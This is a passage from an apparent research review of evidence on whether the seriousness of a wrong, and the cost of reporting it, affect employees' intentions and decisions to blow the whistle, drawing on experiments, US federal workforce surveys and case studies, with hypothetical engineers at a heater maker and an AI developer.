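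Latan and his colleagues found that moral intensity strengthened the link between judging an act wrong and intending to report it. This does not tell us much about probability, because they changed its meaning. They describe it as the impact of the loss in the future, and their examples are retaliation and job loss. An auditor has a reason to report a wrong that will probably hurt investors, but a reason not to if he will probably lose his job. Someone who saw only the label "probability" could take the result as evidence about either kind of harm.

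The flour experiment varied temporal immediacy only by accident, because the graver harm was also the later one. To find out whether delay matters, researchers would have to have one group read about a dust that causes lung disease within a year and another group read about a dust that causes the same disease after 20 years.

There is even less evidence on how concentration of effect relates to reporting. Kusyk and Schwartz found moderate associations for probability, immediacy and concentration, but these were for ethical decisions in general. Someone who would hesitate to sell a drug that harms people 20 years later might still not report a colleague who sells it.

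### Proximity and closeness to the wrongdoer

Proximity has the best experimental evidence of any component, but nearly all of it concerns closeness to the wrongdoer, whereas Jones meant closeness to the victims. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pools 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine a wrongdoer who was either close to them or distant.

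In the pooled experiments, people were slightly less willing to report someone close to them (an effect of −0.21 standard deviations). The margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.00, so the result is borderline. Batolas and colleagues call it no effect in their summary but a significant effect in their results.

The average is not very meaningful because it combines two kinds of closeness with opposite effects. Psychological closeness, such as friendship, lowered the intention to report by 0.46 standard deviations. Hierarchical closeness, meaning that the wrongdoer is a peer rather than a superior, raised it by 0.34.

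The distinction may also explain a result that surprised Batolas and colleagues. In 2005, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled earlier studies and found that people closer to the wrongdoer were more willing to report. This would be expected if those studies had mostly compared peers with bosses.

The seven results on rank agree well. The 16 on psychological closeness range from −1.34 among military cadets in the Philippines to +0.11 in a study where "close" meant only that the wrongdoer was of the same gender. Seriousness may explain some of this variation. Three of the 16 involved danger to patients. Two presented nurses with colleagues who gave the wrong medication or did not wash their hands, and one described a colleague who exaggerated how well a device detected cancer in children. Their effects were −0.22, −0.19 and −0.12, a simple average of about −0.18, compared with about −0.52 for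 the other 13. Perhaps friendship counts for less when a patient could be hurt. Three studies are too few to be sure, and nurses may differ from cadets and students in other ways, but the idea would be worth testing directly.

The results of the American survey that Latan and colleagues used are consistent with the meta-analysis. On a five-point scale, federal employees rated their likelihood of reporting a contractor at 4.41, a coworker in their own group at 4.04, and their supervisor at 3.84.

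Who forged the test matters a lot for the heater engineer. If it was a friend at the next desk, friendship will hold her back, although his lack of power over her will help. The AI engineer would probably be reporting someone senior, because a training run above an agreed limit uses a lot of computation and presumably needed senior approval. He may feel no loyalty to that person, but that person has power over him.

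None of this shows whether people are more willing to report when they feel close to the victims. *Fostering Ethical Whistleblowing Intentions* reports that proximity is significantly related to intention, and Latan and his colleagues argue that auditors may be reluctant to speak up when a wrong does not affect people near them, such as coworkers or family. This is closer to what Jones meant. If they are right, the AI engineer may also be reluctant to report an oversized training run, because it could harm everyone rather than people close to the engineer in particular.

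### Why the results disagree

Seriousness in the broad sense nearly always raises the intention to report, but results are less consistent when researchers split it into components. *Ethical Decision-Making in the Domain of Whistle-Blowing*, a University of California study, found mixed support for Jones's six-component model of moral intensity. Some components influenced observers more than others, and those that predicted how unethical participants considered an act did not predict whether they would report it. Participants' answers also fell into two groups rather than the model's six.

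The difference between judgments and intentions probably explains much of the disagreement. Singer, Mitchell and Turner studied moral intensity and whistleblowing together in 1998, and Latan and his colleagues cite their study for a link between intensity and ethical judgment. But evidence about judgments does not establish what affects intentions. Among the 220 accountants, harm seemed to affect their evaluation, while pressure seemed to affect their intention to report.

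Some researchers treat moral intensity as something that strengthens other motives. Latan, Ringle and Chiappetta Jabbour, in *Whistleblowing Intentions among Public Accountants in Indonesia*, surveyed 256 accountants to test whether motives such as a sense of personal responsibility predicted the intention to report more strongly when the issue seemed more intense. They did for some motives but not all. Intensity could have no effect of its own in such a study and still matter, because even a grave wrong may have little effect on someone who does not think it is their job to act.

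The study of 220 accountants offers context as the explanation. The accountants responded to two different cases, and codes of conduct limit what an auditor may report and to whom. This explanation seems right but not very informative unless someone can predict which components matter in which contexts.

Chance is a less interesting explanation, but I think researchers underrate it. If the true effect of seriousness is 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment with 128 participants will miss it nearly four times in ten. We should therefore expect a few null results even if seriousness always matters, and Fritzsche's may be one of them.

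Finally, some studies may not vary seriousness enough. Wise and colleagues note that earlier researchers usually defined seriousness by financial loss, and a participant may not care much whether a company loses one large sum or a somewhat larger one. Wise and colleagues based it on health instead and wrote two versions of their scenario that differed greatly in seriousness.

### What the ratings cannot show

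Wise and colleagues acknowledge that their students risked nothing, as in any scenario study, and could only notify the authorities or do nothing, whereas a real Franklin could argue with the manager, ask for a transfer, or hand out masks. Wise and colleagues suggest that the men may have had such alternatives in mind, so they warn against concluding that the women were more ethical.

The gender result also shows how much a scenario can leave out. Earlier surveys of real workplaces had suggested that men report wrongdoing more often than women, but in this experiment women were more willing to report it. Wise and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Men have held more of the senior jobs where serious wrongdoing is visible, and women may have known less about where to report and had more to fear from retaliation. The scenario gave everyone the same knowledge and removed the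 danger.

Something similar could happen with seriousness. If the most serious wrongs in real organizations are also the best hidden, or involve the most powerful people, an experiment that varies only seriousness will overstate how much more often people report serious wrongs than minor ones.

The ratings also cannot be converted into numbers of reports. A score of 6.63 out of 9 does not mean that any particular share of students would notify the authorities, and it is possible that most people who circle a 7 would do nothing. The experiments can show that seriousness raises the intention to report, and by roughly how much compared with other factors. The difference between a sore throat and lung disease (about 0.4) moved students by about as much as the difference between a stranger and a friend (0.46) moved participants in the closeness experiments. This comparison is rough, since it sets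 one small study against 16, but it suggests that seriousness is one of several considerations and does not override the others.

### Which harms the scenarios describe

The 22 closeness experiments give a fair idea of the scenarios that participants in this field read. Eleven involve accounting, auditing or fraud, three involve danger to patients, two involve cadets who break an honour code, two involve researchers who fudge data, and two involve failing software projects. The table compares some of these scenarios, and the flour dust, with the undeclared training run. Its last column is a rough judgment.

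| Scenario | Who bears the harm | How likely and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| An audit partner lets a client overstate its profits | Investors and lenders | Already under way |
| A carer steals from older people with poor sight | The people in her care | Certain, already done |
| A nurse gives the wrong medication | One patient | Fairly likely, within hours or days |
| A colleague exaggerates how well a device detects cancer in children | Children whose cancer doctors miss | Likely once doctors use the device |
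| A software team hides that its project is failing | Mostly the employer | Nearly certain, within months |
| A manager runs a dusty process at night | Workers and neighbours | Uncertain, over many years |
| An AI developer does not declare a training run | Possibly everyone | Unknown, perhaps never |

Most of the scenarios describe harms that are familiar, fairly certain and limited to a modest number of people. The flour dust scenario comes closest to the AI engineer's case, because the harm is delayed and would also affect part of the surrounding community. But the danger of lung disease from dust is widely understood, students read about the link in the story, and few people are at risk. The American survey question about an activity that "might endanger people's lives" includes some uncertainty, and respondents gave it nearly the highest rating, but the wording leaves out how uncertain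 the danger is and how many lives are involved.

None of these studies tested a harm that was improbable, remote and spread over the whole public. A study could easily do so by having one group read about a product that will certainly kill ten people, and another about one that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million. The expected number of deaths is ten in both, so a difference in the groups' intentions to report would show how people weigh size against probability. A third group could read that experts disagree about whether the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred, which is closer to the information an engineer at an AI company would have.

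## What people who witnessed real wrongdoing did

Unlike participants in a scenario experiment, who know the facts and have nothing to lose, people who come across wrongdoing at work often know less and may lose a lot by reporting it. The best evidence about them comes from workforce surveys that compare people who reported wrongdoing with those who saw it but did not report it.

The largest of these surveys cover the US federal government. In 1980, 1983, 1992 and 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose figures Near and Miceli cited, asked federal employees about wrongdoing.

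### How many observers reported

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares the first two surveys. In 1980, 45% of 8,592 respondents said they had personally seen an illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and 70% of these observers did not report it. In 1983, when the board surveyed more agencies, only 23% said they had, but again 70% of the observers did not report it.

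The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) covers the 1992 survey, which 13,432 employees answered. By then 18% had seen an illegal or wasteful activity, and half of them had reported it to someone other than a friend, relative or coworker.

Seriousness cannot easily explain why reporting rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992. About the same share of observers put the cost of the wrong at $1,000 or more (46% and 44%), and waste from badly managed programmes was the most common complaint in both years. The board suggested that a 1989 law protecting whistleblowers had helped, along with agency programmes that invited employees to point out problems. If so, the setting can change the reporting rate by about 20 percentage points while the wrongs stay much the same.

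The board let respondents decide what counted as illegal or wasteful, so its surveys measured what employees thought was wrong. In 1992, some respondents listed the promotion of women and minorities as waste. Others in the same offices presumably saw the same promotions and thought them fair, so they would not have counted as observers of wrongdoing.

### Reporting by type and cost of the wrong

In 1992, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked observers to pick the most serious wrong they had seen. The table shows how many observers chose each type and how many of them reported it. The first column of figures comes from the board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), which compares the 1992 and 2010 surveys.

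| Most serious wrong observed, 1992 | Share of observers who chose it | Share of those who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to public health or safety | 4.8% | 78% |
| Bribes or kickbacks | 0.2% | 78% |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 13.0% | 59% |
| Payments or services to ineligible people | 5.0% | 56% |
| Theft of federal funds | 1.9% | 53% |
| Waste from a badly managed programme | 35.3% | 52% |
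| Unfair advantage to a contractor | 3.9% | 46% |
| Waste from unnecessary or deficient goods | 17.9% | 41% |
| Theft of federal property | 6.3% | 37% |
| Use of an official position for personal benefit | 11.9% | 35% |

We can learn almost nothing from the figure for bribes, because 0.2% of some 2,400 observers is about five people. The figure for dangers to health or safety is much more reliable. It comes from roughly 115 people, so the true share is probably between 70% and 86%. Observers reported about 48% of all the other wrongs combined.

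Researchers often express a gap like this as an odds ratio. The odds of reporting are the share who report divided by the share who do not. For health and safety dangers the odds are 78/22, or about 3.5, and for everything else they are 48/52, or about 0.9. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that the type of wrong made no difference. The ratio is easy to misread, because people were only about 1.6 times as likely to report a danger (78% against 48%), not 3.9 times.

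This is probably good evidence that people report more serious wrongdoing more often, but dangers to health and petty theft differ in other ways too. Nurses and safety inspectors have a duty to report dangers, and usually a form for doing so. The board suggested that observers may have had less confidence that anyone would act on theft or misuse of office.

In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 1983 survey, 43% of observers of wrongdoing in medical or health jobs had reported what they saw, compared with 20% of those in accounting or economics. The board thought this might be because health staff see wrongs that threaten lives, while accountants see improper transactions. Health staff may also work in places where reporting is more routine. The board did not publish how often the two groups reported the same type of wrong, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

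The evidence on financial cost is weaker. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board noted that observers of theft of federal property or misuse of an official position were more likely to report it when they thought it had cost more, but the Board did not publish the rates. Across types of wrongdoing, cost seems to matter little. Observers of badly managed programmes were much more likely than observers of other wrongs to put the cost above $100,000 (31% against 8%), but only slightly more likely to report what they saw (52% against 48%).

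Distance from the wrongdoing may be part of the reason. Seventy percent of those who complained of a badly managed programme had seen it outside their own workgroup, and the board pointed out that outsiders may not know why managers made a decision. An employee who believes that a programme wastes millions may still wonder whether there is a good reason for the spending.

For *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004), Near, Rehg and colleagues surveyed employees of a large US military base. Employees who had observed mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were more likely to report them than those who had observed theft, waste, discrimination or safety problems. This suggests that people are not always most likely to report dangers.

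The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The federal questionnaire described a situation or practice that "poses a danger to public health or safety", while a "safety problem" on a military base could be a missing guard rail. Unless researchers also measure how serious each case was, a low reporting rate for a type of wrongdoing may only mean that most cases were minor.

### What employees said would move them

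In 2010, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board also asked all employees, including those who had seen nothing wrong, what would encourage them to report. 97% said it would be important that the activity might endanger people's lives. The next most common answers were a serious cost to the government (92%) and the prospect that someone would correct the problem (90%). Only 16% said a cash award would be important.

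These answers fit the high reporting rate for dangers to health or safety, but people reported less often than their answers would suggest. In 1992, 96% called danger to life a very important reason to report, yet 22% of those who had seen a danger to health or safety did not report it to anyone who could act. Some of those dangers were presumably not deadly, and people can consider a reason important and still decide not to report.

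The 1992 survey also suggests that people overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. The share of employees who said they were somewhat or very likely to report a wrongdoer ranged from 69%, if it was their own supervisor, to 92%, if it was a contractor. Yet only half of those who had observed wrongdoing had reported it. The groups differ, since most of the employees who predicted their own behaviour had seen no wrongdoing, but it is unlikely that the observers were so much more timid than everyone else.

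Few people who kept quiet about real wrongdoing said they did so because it was not serious enough. In 1980, 12% of observers who did not report said they had not thought the matter important enough, and in 1983 only 1% did. In 1992, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board again found that relatively few gave this reason. The most common reason in all three years was that they did not think anything would be done. By contrast, when employees were asked in 2010 what would affect their decision whether to report a wrong, 58% said that concern that it "might not be serious enough" would do so at least to some extent.

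The surveys probably understate how much seriousness matters in practice, because they filter out minor wrongs before they ask about reporting. An employee who thinks a padded expense claim is trivial will probably say that he has seen no illegal or wasteful activity, so the board will never ask why he did not report it. Employees who say they have seen such activity then describe the most serious thing they saw. By that point, most of the wrongs that people consider too small to report have dropped out, along with the people on whom seriousness had the largest effect.

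### Doubt, fear and loyalty in the 2010 survey

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) used the 2010 survey to compare employees who reported wrongdoing with those who saw it but did not report it. Of the 42,020 employees who responded, 3,770 had seen wrongdoing. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a member of Congress, and 1,312 had told nobody.

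Dungan and colleagues left out of their analysis 601 people who had told only family, friends, coworkers or someone they classed as "other". Most of these people also failed to report by the usual definition of whistleblowing. Leaving them out raises the share of reporters from 48% of all the observers who answered the question to 57% of those in the analysis.

Dungan and colleagues used factor analysis to reduce 147 survey questions to 14 factors. They then used all 14 together to predict how likely observers said they were to report a wrongdoer in future and whether they had reported the wrongdoing they saw. The table shows five of the factors. The coefficients for intention are 0 when there is no link. For behaviour, the table gives the odds ratio for a one-point difference on the factor's scale, and a ratio of 1 means no link.

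| Factor | Intention (standardised coefficient) | Behaviour (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others outside the organization | 0.122 | 1.32 |
| Loyalty to colleagues and the organization | −0.189 | 0.88 |
| Fear of reprisal | −0.073 | 1.00 (no clear link) |
| Doubts about seriousness or proof | 0.008 (no clear link) | 0.83 |
| Importance of being protected | −0.032 (no clear link) | 0.85 |

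People who cared more about others outside the organization were more likely to have reported. For an observer with the sample's average 57% chance of reporting, scoring one point higher on concern for others would raise that chance to about 64% (odds ratio 1.32). One more point of doubt, on a four-point scale, would lower it to about 53%. These effects are moderate, and neither would determine whether most people report.

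The doubts factor comes closest to measuring perceived seriousness, but it combines the concern that the wrong might not be serious enough with concerns that it might not amount to fraud, waste, abuse or a danger, and that the observer might not have enough proof. An engineer who was sure a valve was deadly but had lost the test sheet could therefore score as high as one who had the sheet but thought the valve harmless. The questions also concerned a wrong that the respondent might see "tomorrow", so they measured how much doubts would generally matter to him rather than how much doubt he had about the wrong he had seen.

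Doubt may predict behaviour but not intention because of how the board worded the question about intention. It asked how likely people were to report "when the wrongdoer is" a supervisor, a coworker and so on, which assumes that someone has done wrong and leaves respondents nothing to doubt. The heater engineer, by contrast, has to decide whether a sheet is forged, and the AI engineer whether one large training run is really two smaller ones.

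Fear of reprisal shows the opposite pattern. People who feared reprisal said they were less likely to report, but they were no less likely to have actually reported. Fear may still keep people quiet, because observers answered the questions about fear after they had made their decision, and reporting can itself lead to reprisal. About a third of the reporters whose identity became known in 2010 said they had suffered reprisal or threats of it. Someone who has lost a promotion for reporting will probably say she fears losing the next one. If reporting makes people more afraid, and fear makes people less likely to report, the two effects could cancel out.

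Other findings also suggest that fear matters. People who thought it important to be protected from reprisal and to stay anonymous were less likely to have reported. This factor was in the same analysis as fear, so it may have absorbed some of fear's effect. In the 1983 survey, 42% of observers with more than 30 years of service had reported, compared with at most 31% in any group with less. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board pointed out that many of these long-serving employees could retire and so had less to fear. They may also have held more senior posts, in which people are more often expected to point out problems.

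Dungan and colleagues' model predicted who reported wrongdoing significantly better when it also included how often the wrong occurred and how much it seemed to have cost. Concern for others still predicted reporting, but the link with loyalty became too weak to distinguish clearly from chance. Perhaps people are more willing to set loyalty aside when a wrong is large or keeps happening.

The survey's main limit for anyone interested in dangerous products or dangerous AI is that few observers saw a danger to public health or safety. About 60% of them described waste, 14% unfairness such as bribery or favouritism, and only 4% a danger of this kind, which is about 150 of the 42,020 respondents. The analysis therefore mostly explains why civil servants report waste, and different factors could matter in decisions to report a forged safety test.

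### Personal victimization and seriousness in Australia

*Prediction of Whistleblowing or Non-reporting Observation* (Cassematis and Wortley, 2013) compared Australian public-sector employees who had reported wrongdoing with those who had observed it but not reported it. The comparison covered personal characteristics, attitudes to work, and features of the situation. The strongest predictors of reporting were how serious the wrong seemed and whether the observer felt personally victimized by it. Fear of reprisals also helped distinguish the two groups, but age, gender, length of service, job satisfaction and trust in management did not.

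It makes sense that victims report more, since they know that harm has occurred, do not need to imagine how someone else feels, and may want redress for themselves. In Jones's terms, their proximity is as high as it can be. But counting their reports also means that some of what surveys call whistleblowing is people complaining about their own treatment. Neither engineer is in that position. The heater engineer has read letters from the victims, and the AI engineer would be a victim only in the sense that everyone would.

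Cassematis and Wortley's result is some of the strongest survey evidence that perceived seriousness affects what people do about wrongdoing. But it has the same weakness as the federal data on fear, because people rated the seriousness after they had decided what to do.

### Ratings made after the decision

Suppose 100 employees see the same forged record, and all of them initially rate its seriousness 3 out of 5. Fifty report it because they happen to have an approachable manager, and the other fifty stay silent. Over the next few months, the reporters talk to investigators, learn more about the consequences, and raise their rating to 4. The others don't want to think they ignored something serious, and they lower theirs to 2. A researcher who surveys all 100 a year later will find that their ratings predict reporting perfectly, although perceived seriousness did not affect who reported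 the forgery.

Dungan and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with their own data, because respondents may have described their moral concerns in a way that justified what they had done. They therefore ran a second study with 150 American workers recruited online, who answered questions about their values and workplace before they knew that the study was about whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty again predicted workers' intentions to report wrongdoing, but this study did not measure whether they had actually reported any.

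Ratings of seriousness can also be distorted in the opposite direction. A reporter may lower her rating after her managers explain that the payment was legal, and a silent observer may raise his out of guilt. Researchers cannot tell from a survey taken afterwards which kind of change is more common.

Self-justification can change how serious people say a wrong was more easily than what type of wrong they say it was. Someone who saw a colleague steal a laptop is unlikely to remember it a year later as a danger to public health. The large gap in reporting between dangers to health or safety and other wrongs in 1992 is therefore unlikely to come mainly from self-justification. Few silent observers called the wrong unimportant, which is also evidence against self-justification, although those who had completely convinced themselves that nothing was wrong may have told the board that they saw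 no wrongdoing.

The scenario experiments help with this problem too, because researchers randomly assigned who read about the grave wrong. They show that seriousness can raise people's willingness to report, and the surveys show that people who saw graver wrongs were more likely to have reported them. Together, these findings make it reasonable to think that seriousness affects behaviour. The size of the effect is unclear, because nobody can tell how much of the link in Cassematis and Wortley's data arose after the event.

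Researchers could do better by asking people outside the organization, who do not know whether anyone reported, to rate each wrong from a written description. They could also run experiments on real reporting. Dungan and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which people on an online marketplace reported more actual wrongdoing after being prompted to value fairness over loyalty. Researchers could use the same method to vary how much harm a wrong does.

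### Why intentions are easier to predict than behaviour

In their 2005 meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting.

In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange had an experimenter ask 149 students at a Dutch university to write a statement urging other students to join a study of sensory deprivation. He told them that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, but that the statement should be enthusiastic and leave this out. He then left the room. The students could write the statement, refuse, or report the study to the university's research committee by putting a form in a mailbox, anonymously if they wished.

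About 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused without reporting, and 9.4% reported the experimenter. Bocchiaro and colleagues also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Of these students, 64.5% said they would report the experimenter, and fewer than 4% said they would write the statement.

The risk of reporting can hardly explain a gap of 55 percentage points, since the students had no job to lose and could leave their names off the form. The difference came from something about being in the room, where a man with authority was giving instructions and there was little time to think. It may not have occurred to some of the students that they were facing a moral choice. Those who only read about the situation already knew the researchers were interested in whether they would obey.

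Such differences can even reverse a result. In the 1983 federal survey, 34% of male observers and 22% of female observers had reported the wrongdoing, the opposite of the pattern in the flour dust experiment. Dungan and colleagues note a similar reversal for moral reasoning. People who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to say they would report in studies of hypothetical cases, but less likely to report in a 1991 field experiment on real decisions.

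Part of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from how researchers measure them. They usually measure intention on a scale of several points but behaviour as a yes or no, which loses information. Suppose perceived seriousness has a correlation of 0.40 with people's underlying inclination to report. If half of them report, the correlation between seriousness and the yes-or-no outcome falls to about 0.32. If only 9.4% report, as in the Dutch experiment, it falls to about 0.23. Unless researchers correct for this, seriousness will look less important for behaviour than for intention, even when it matters equally for both.

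Questionnaires also inflate the link between perceived seriousness and intention to report, because someone who has just ticked "very serious" will feel some pressure to be consistent and tick "very likely to report". Real observers decide at a different time from the questionnaire, in an office with a particular manager, and perhaps with a colleague who has already reported the matter. In 1992, 12% of silent observers said that someone had already reported it. These circumstances may be unrelated to how serious the wrong was, and each of them weakens the correlation between seriousness and reporting.

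### Thirty people who did report

Case studies can describe a decision in more detail than a questionnaire. Beri and Baker recorded 58 pieces of information about each of 30 whistleblowers, usually spending 90 minutes to three hours on a case. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. The most common types of wrongdoing were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%).

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have moral reasons for reporting, often alongside other reasons. At least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation from employers or others. Beri and Baker give ranges because the sources left some facts unclear, and they tried not to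 take whistleblowers' flattering accounts of their own motives at face value.

A sample made up only of reporters cannot show that moral motives and good knowledge of the wrong lead people to report. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who see wrongdoing, 100 report it, 87 of them for moral reasons. If 870 of the 1,000 felt the same moral concern, then 10% of the concerned people reported and so did 10% of the others, so moral concern made no difference. If only 300 felt it, then 29% of the concerned people reported and only about 2% of the others, so it made a large difference. The figure of 87% is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how many of the people who stayed silent felt the concern, and the sample includes none of those people.

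The same problem makes the effect of seriousness hard to judge. Safety violations make up 20% of the 30 cases, but dangers to health or safety make up only 4% of the wrongdoing federal observers saw in 2010. This roughly fivefold difference may exist because of how Beri and Baker chose their cases, rather than because safety violations produce more whistleblowers. They drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a group that works with whistleblowers. Such lists are probably more likely to include someone who exposed a deadly product than someone who exposed a wasteful contract.

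The information that Beri and Baker gathered about colleagues who kept quiet does not fill this gap. They used it when judging the whistleblowers' motives, but did not publish it separately because it was too patchy. They note that their finding on motives agrees with a 2010 study of whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, who most often cited integrity, justice and altruism. This agreement makes it more likely that the motives are typical of whistleblowers, but it does not show how whistleblowers differ from people who stay silent, because everyone in the pharmaceutical study had also reported.

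## How seriousness is weighed against the cost of reporting

Someone who saw wrongdoing and told nobody may have thought it too minor to report, or may have thought it very serious but decided that reporting it would harm her too much. Better evidence of harm might persuade an observer who thinks a wrong is minor to report it, but it would do little to change the decision of one who already thinks it serious and is afraid of losing her job.

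Three main accounts describe how people combine seriousness and cost. People may add up the reasons on each side, so that enough seriousness offsets a given cost. They may ignore minor wrongs and think about cost only once a wrong passes a threshold of seriousness. Or cost may matter a lot for some wrongs and hardly at all for others, which statisticians call an interaction.

### Seriousness minus cost

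The idea of weighing seriousness against the cost of reporting grew out of a 1986 essay by J. W. Graham on principled organizational dissent, meaning protest by employees who object to a practice on grounds of conscience. Graham argued that how serious an act seems depends partly on the facts and partly on a person's tendency to exaggerate or play down its severity. She thought the main personal cost of reporting was the risk of reprisal from others in the organization.

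Schultz, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *An Investigation of the Reporting of Questionable Acts in an International Setting*, tested a model based on these ideas. Ayers and Kaplan (2005) describe the study in *Wrongdoing by Consultants*. In the model, a person who learns of a questionable act assesses how serious it is, how responsible she is for reporting it, and what reporting would cost her. In the test, managers and professional staff from three countries read six invented cases, made the three assessments for each, and said whether they would report.

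People who saw a higher cost were less willing to report, and people who felt more responsible were much more willing. Seriousness raised the intention to report when Schultz and colleagues analysed all three countries together, but they found no significant effect among the Americans alone. In 2001, Kaplan and Whitecotton applied the same model to auditors whose supervisor had received a job offer from a client. Responsibility and cost again affected the intention to report, but seriousness did not.

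Seriousness may still matter despite these results. Kaplan and Whitecotton also found that people who thought the act more serious felt more responsible for reporting it. If seriousness affects people mainly by making them feel responsible, much of its effect will appear as an effect of responsibility when an analysis includes both.

Leaving responsibility out to keep the arithmetic short, the sum is:

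score = seriousness − cost, and the person reports if the score is above 0.

### A threshold of seriousness

Jones thought that people do not always weigh up an issue in the first place. As Wise and colleagues note, he suggested that an act must reach a threshold of moral intensity before people recognize it as a moral matter and begin to make an ethical decision. If the same is true of reporting, someone who sees a wrong below the threshold never asks what a report would cost. A simple version is:

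the person reports if seriousness is at least 7 (invented) and cost is at most 6 (invented).

Suppose the heater engineer rates seriousness and cost from 0 to 10, and puts the cost of reporting at 5. At first she believes the forged test concerned only a valve that rattles. Then she learns that the valve sometimes shuts the heater off in winter, and later she finds the complaints folder. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

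| What she knows | Seriousness (invented) | Sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve rattles | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1, stays silent | 4 is below 7, stays silent |
| The heater shuts off in winter | 6 | 6 − 5 = 1, reports | 6 is below 7, stays silent |
| The valve has injured customers | 8 | 8 − 5 = 3, reports | 8 is above 7 and 5 is below 6, reports |

When seriousness rises from 4 to 6, she decides to report under the sum but not under the threshold. She decides to report under the threshold only when seriousness rises from 6 to 8.

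The two formulas also differ on what happens when reporting becomes safer. If the company sets up a trustworthy hotline and her cost of reporting falls from 5 to 1 (both numbers are invented), the sum for the rattling valve becomes 4 − 1 = 3, and she reports it. Under the threshold formula she stays silent, because she never considered reporting a rattle. The AI engineer could be in the same position if he thinks of the undeclared training run as a paperwork problem. Legal protection will then not affect his decision until something persuades him that the run matters.

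The formulas also give different results when the cost is higher. With an invented cost of 9 and seriousness of 10, the sum is still positive and she reports, but under the threshold formula she stays silent because the cost exceeds her limit of 6. That limit is a further assumption. She might instead apply the sum to every wrong that passes the threshold, and would then report this one.

### Threatened retaliation

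Researchers have to vary seriousness and cost in the same experiment to find out which account is right. Masser and Brown (1996), in *When Would You Do It?*, used a questionnaire with 48 white-collar workers to examine the effects of threatened retaliation, the seriousness of the malpractice, and the observer's occupational status. The workers were more likely to say they would report when the malpractice was serious and when the threat of retaliation was low, but the effect of retaliation was significant only for serious white-collar malpractice.

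This looks like an interaction. It also partly fits a threshold of seriousness, because people who would not have reported a minor wrong anyway have no reason to worry about reprisals. But a threshold does not explain why retaliation had no significant effect on reporting serious malpractice in other kinds of work. Perhaps the white-collar workers could more vividly imagine what they stood to lose in a job like their own.

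The pattern could also be due to chance. Even if retaliation lowered willingness to report by 0.4 standard deviations for every kind of malpractice, an experiment comparing two groups of 24 would detect the effect only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need to test directly whether the effect was larger for one kind of malpractice than for another.

The workers were also more likely to report if they thought a report would change something. Neither formula includes this, but one could add it by multiplying seriousness by the chance that the report works, in line with expectancy theory.

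### Anonymity

Ayers and Kaplan studied a case in which reporting could have few drawbacks for the person reporting. They analysed answers from 74 graduate business students, who imagined being a systems analyst at a clothing retailer and overhearing two consultants plan to cheat the retailer of $300,000. In one version, the consultants plan to bill for six months spent redoing work because of their own mistake. In the other, they plan to use inexperienced staff and charge for experienced ones.

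On seven-point scales, the students rated the seriousness of the plan, their responsibility for reporting it, and the personal cost of telling management or of calling an anonymous hotline. They rated the cost of telling management at 4.9 and of calling the hotline at 2.6. Yet they were about as likely to tell management (5.3) as to call the hotline (5.4).

In Ayers and Kaplan's estimates, each extra point of seriousness was associated with a 0.26-point rise in intention to report to management, and each extra point of cost with a 0.20-point fall. For the hotline, the figures were 0.39 and 0.25. Responsibility was also associated with intention to report to management (0.47), but not clearly with intention to use the hotline.

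By these weights, cutting the cost of telling management by 2.3 points, the gap between the two channels, would count as much for a student as raising seriousness by about 1.8 points. The students already rated seriousness at 5.4 on average, only 1.6 points below the top of the scale. This suggests that reducing a high personal cost can have as much effect as making a fairly serious wrong look as serious as possible.

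But the average intention to use the hotline hardly rose, when the lower cost should also have raised it by about half a point. Ayers and Kaplan suggest that people expect anonymous reports to be less effective, which would offset the gain in safety. This is a guess, since they did not ask the students about effectiveness, but Masser and Brown's finding on whether reports bring change makes it plausible.

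In *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, Kaplan and Schultz (2007) randomly assigned evening MBA students to a company where they could report to management or internal audit, or to one that also had an anonymous hotline. Students with the hotline were less likely to say they would use the other two channels. Some people who call a hotline would therefore have reported without it, perhaps in a way that made it easier for an investigator to ask them questions.

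The results on anonymity are consistent with an additive model, because seriousness and cost both mattered in both reporting channels. They are not strong evidence for it, since Ayers and Kaplan entered seriousness and cost as separate terms, which assumes that a one-point increase in cost has the same effect however serious the wrongdoing is.

Their separate results for the two versions allow a rough check of Masser and Brown's result. Students thought the overbilling more serious than the use of inexperienced staff (5.87 against 5.18), although both would cost the retailer $300,000. Each one-point rise in the cost of reporting went with a fall in the intention to tell management of 0.26 in the overbilling version and 0.16 in the other. The difference between these falls is in the direction that Masser and Brown's result would suggest, but it would have to be about four times as large to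 be statistically significant.

### Rewards and fines

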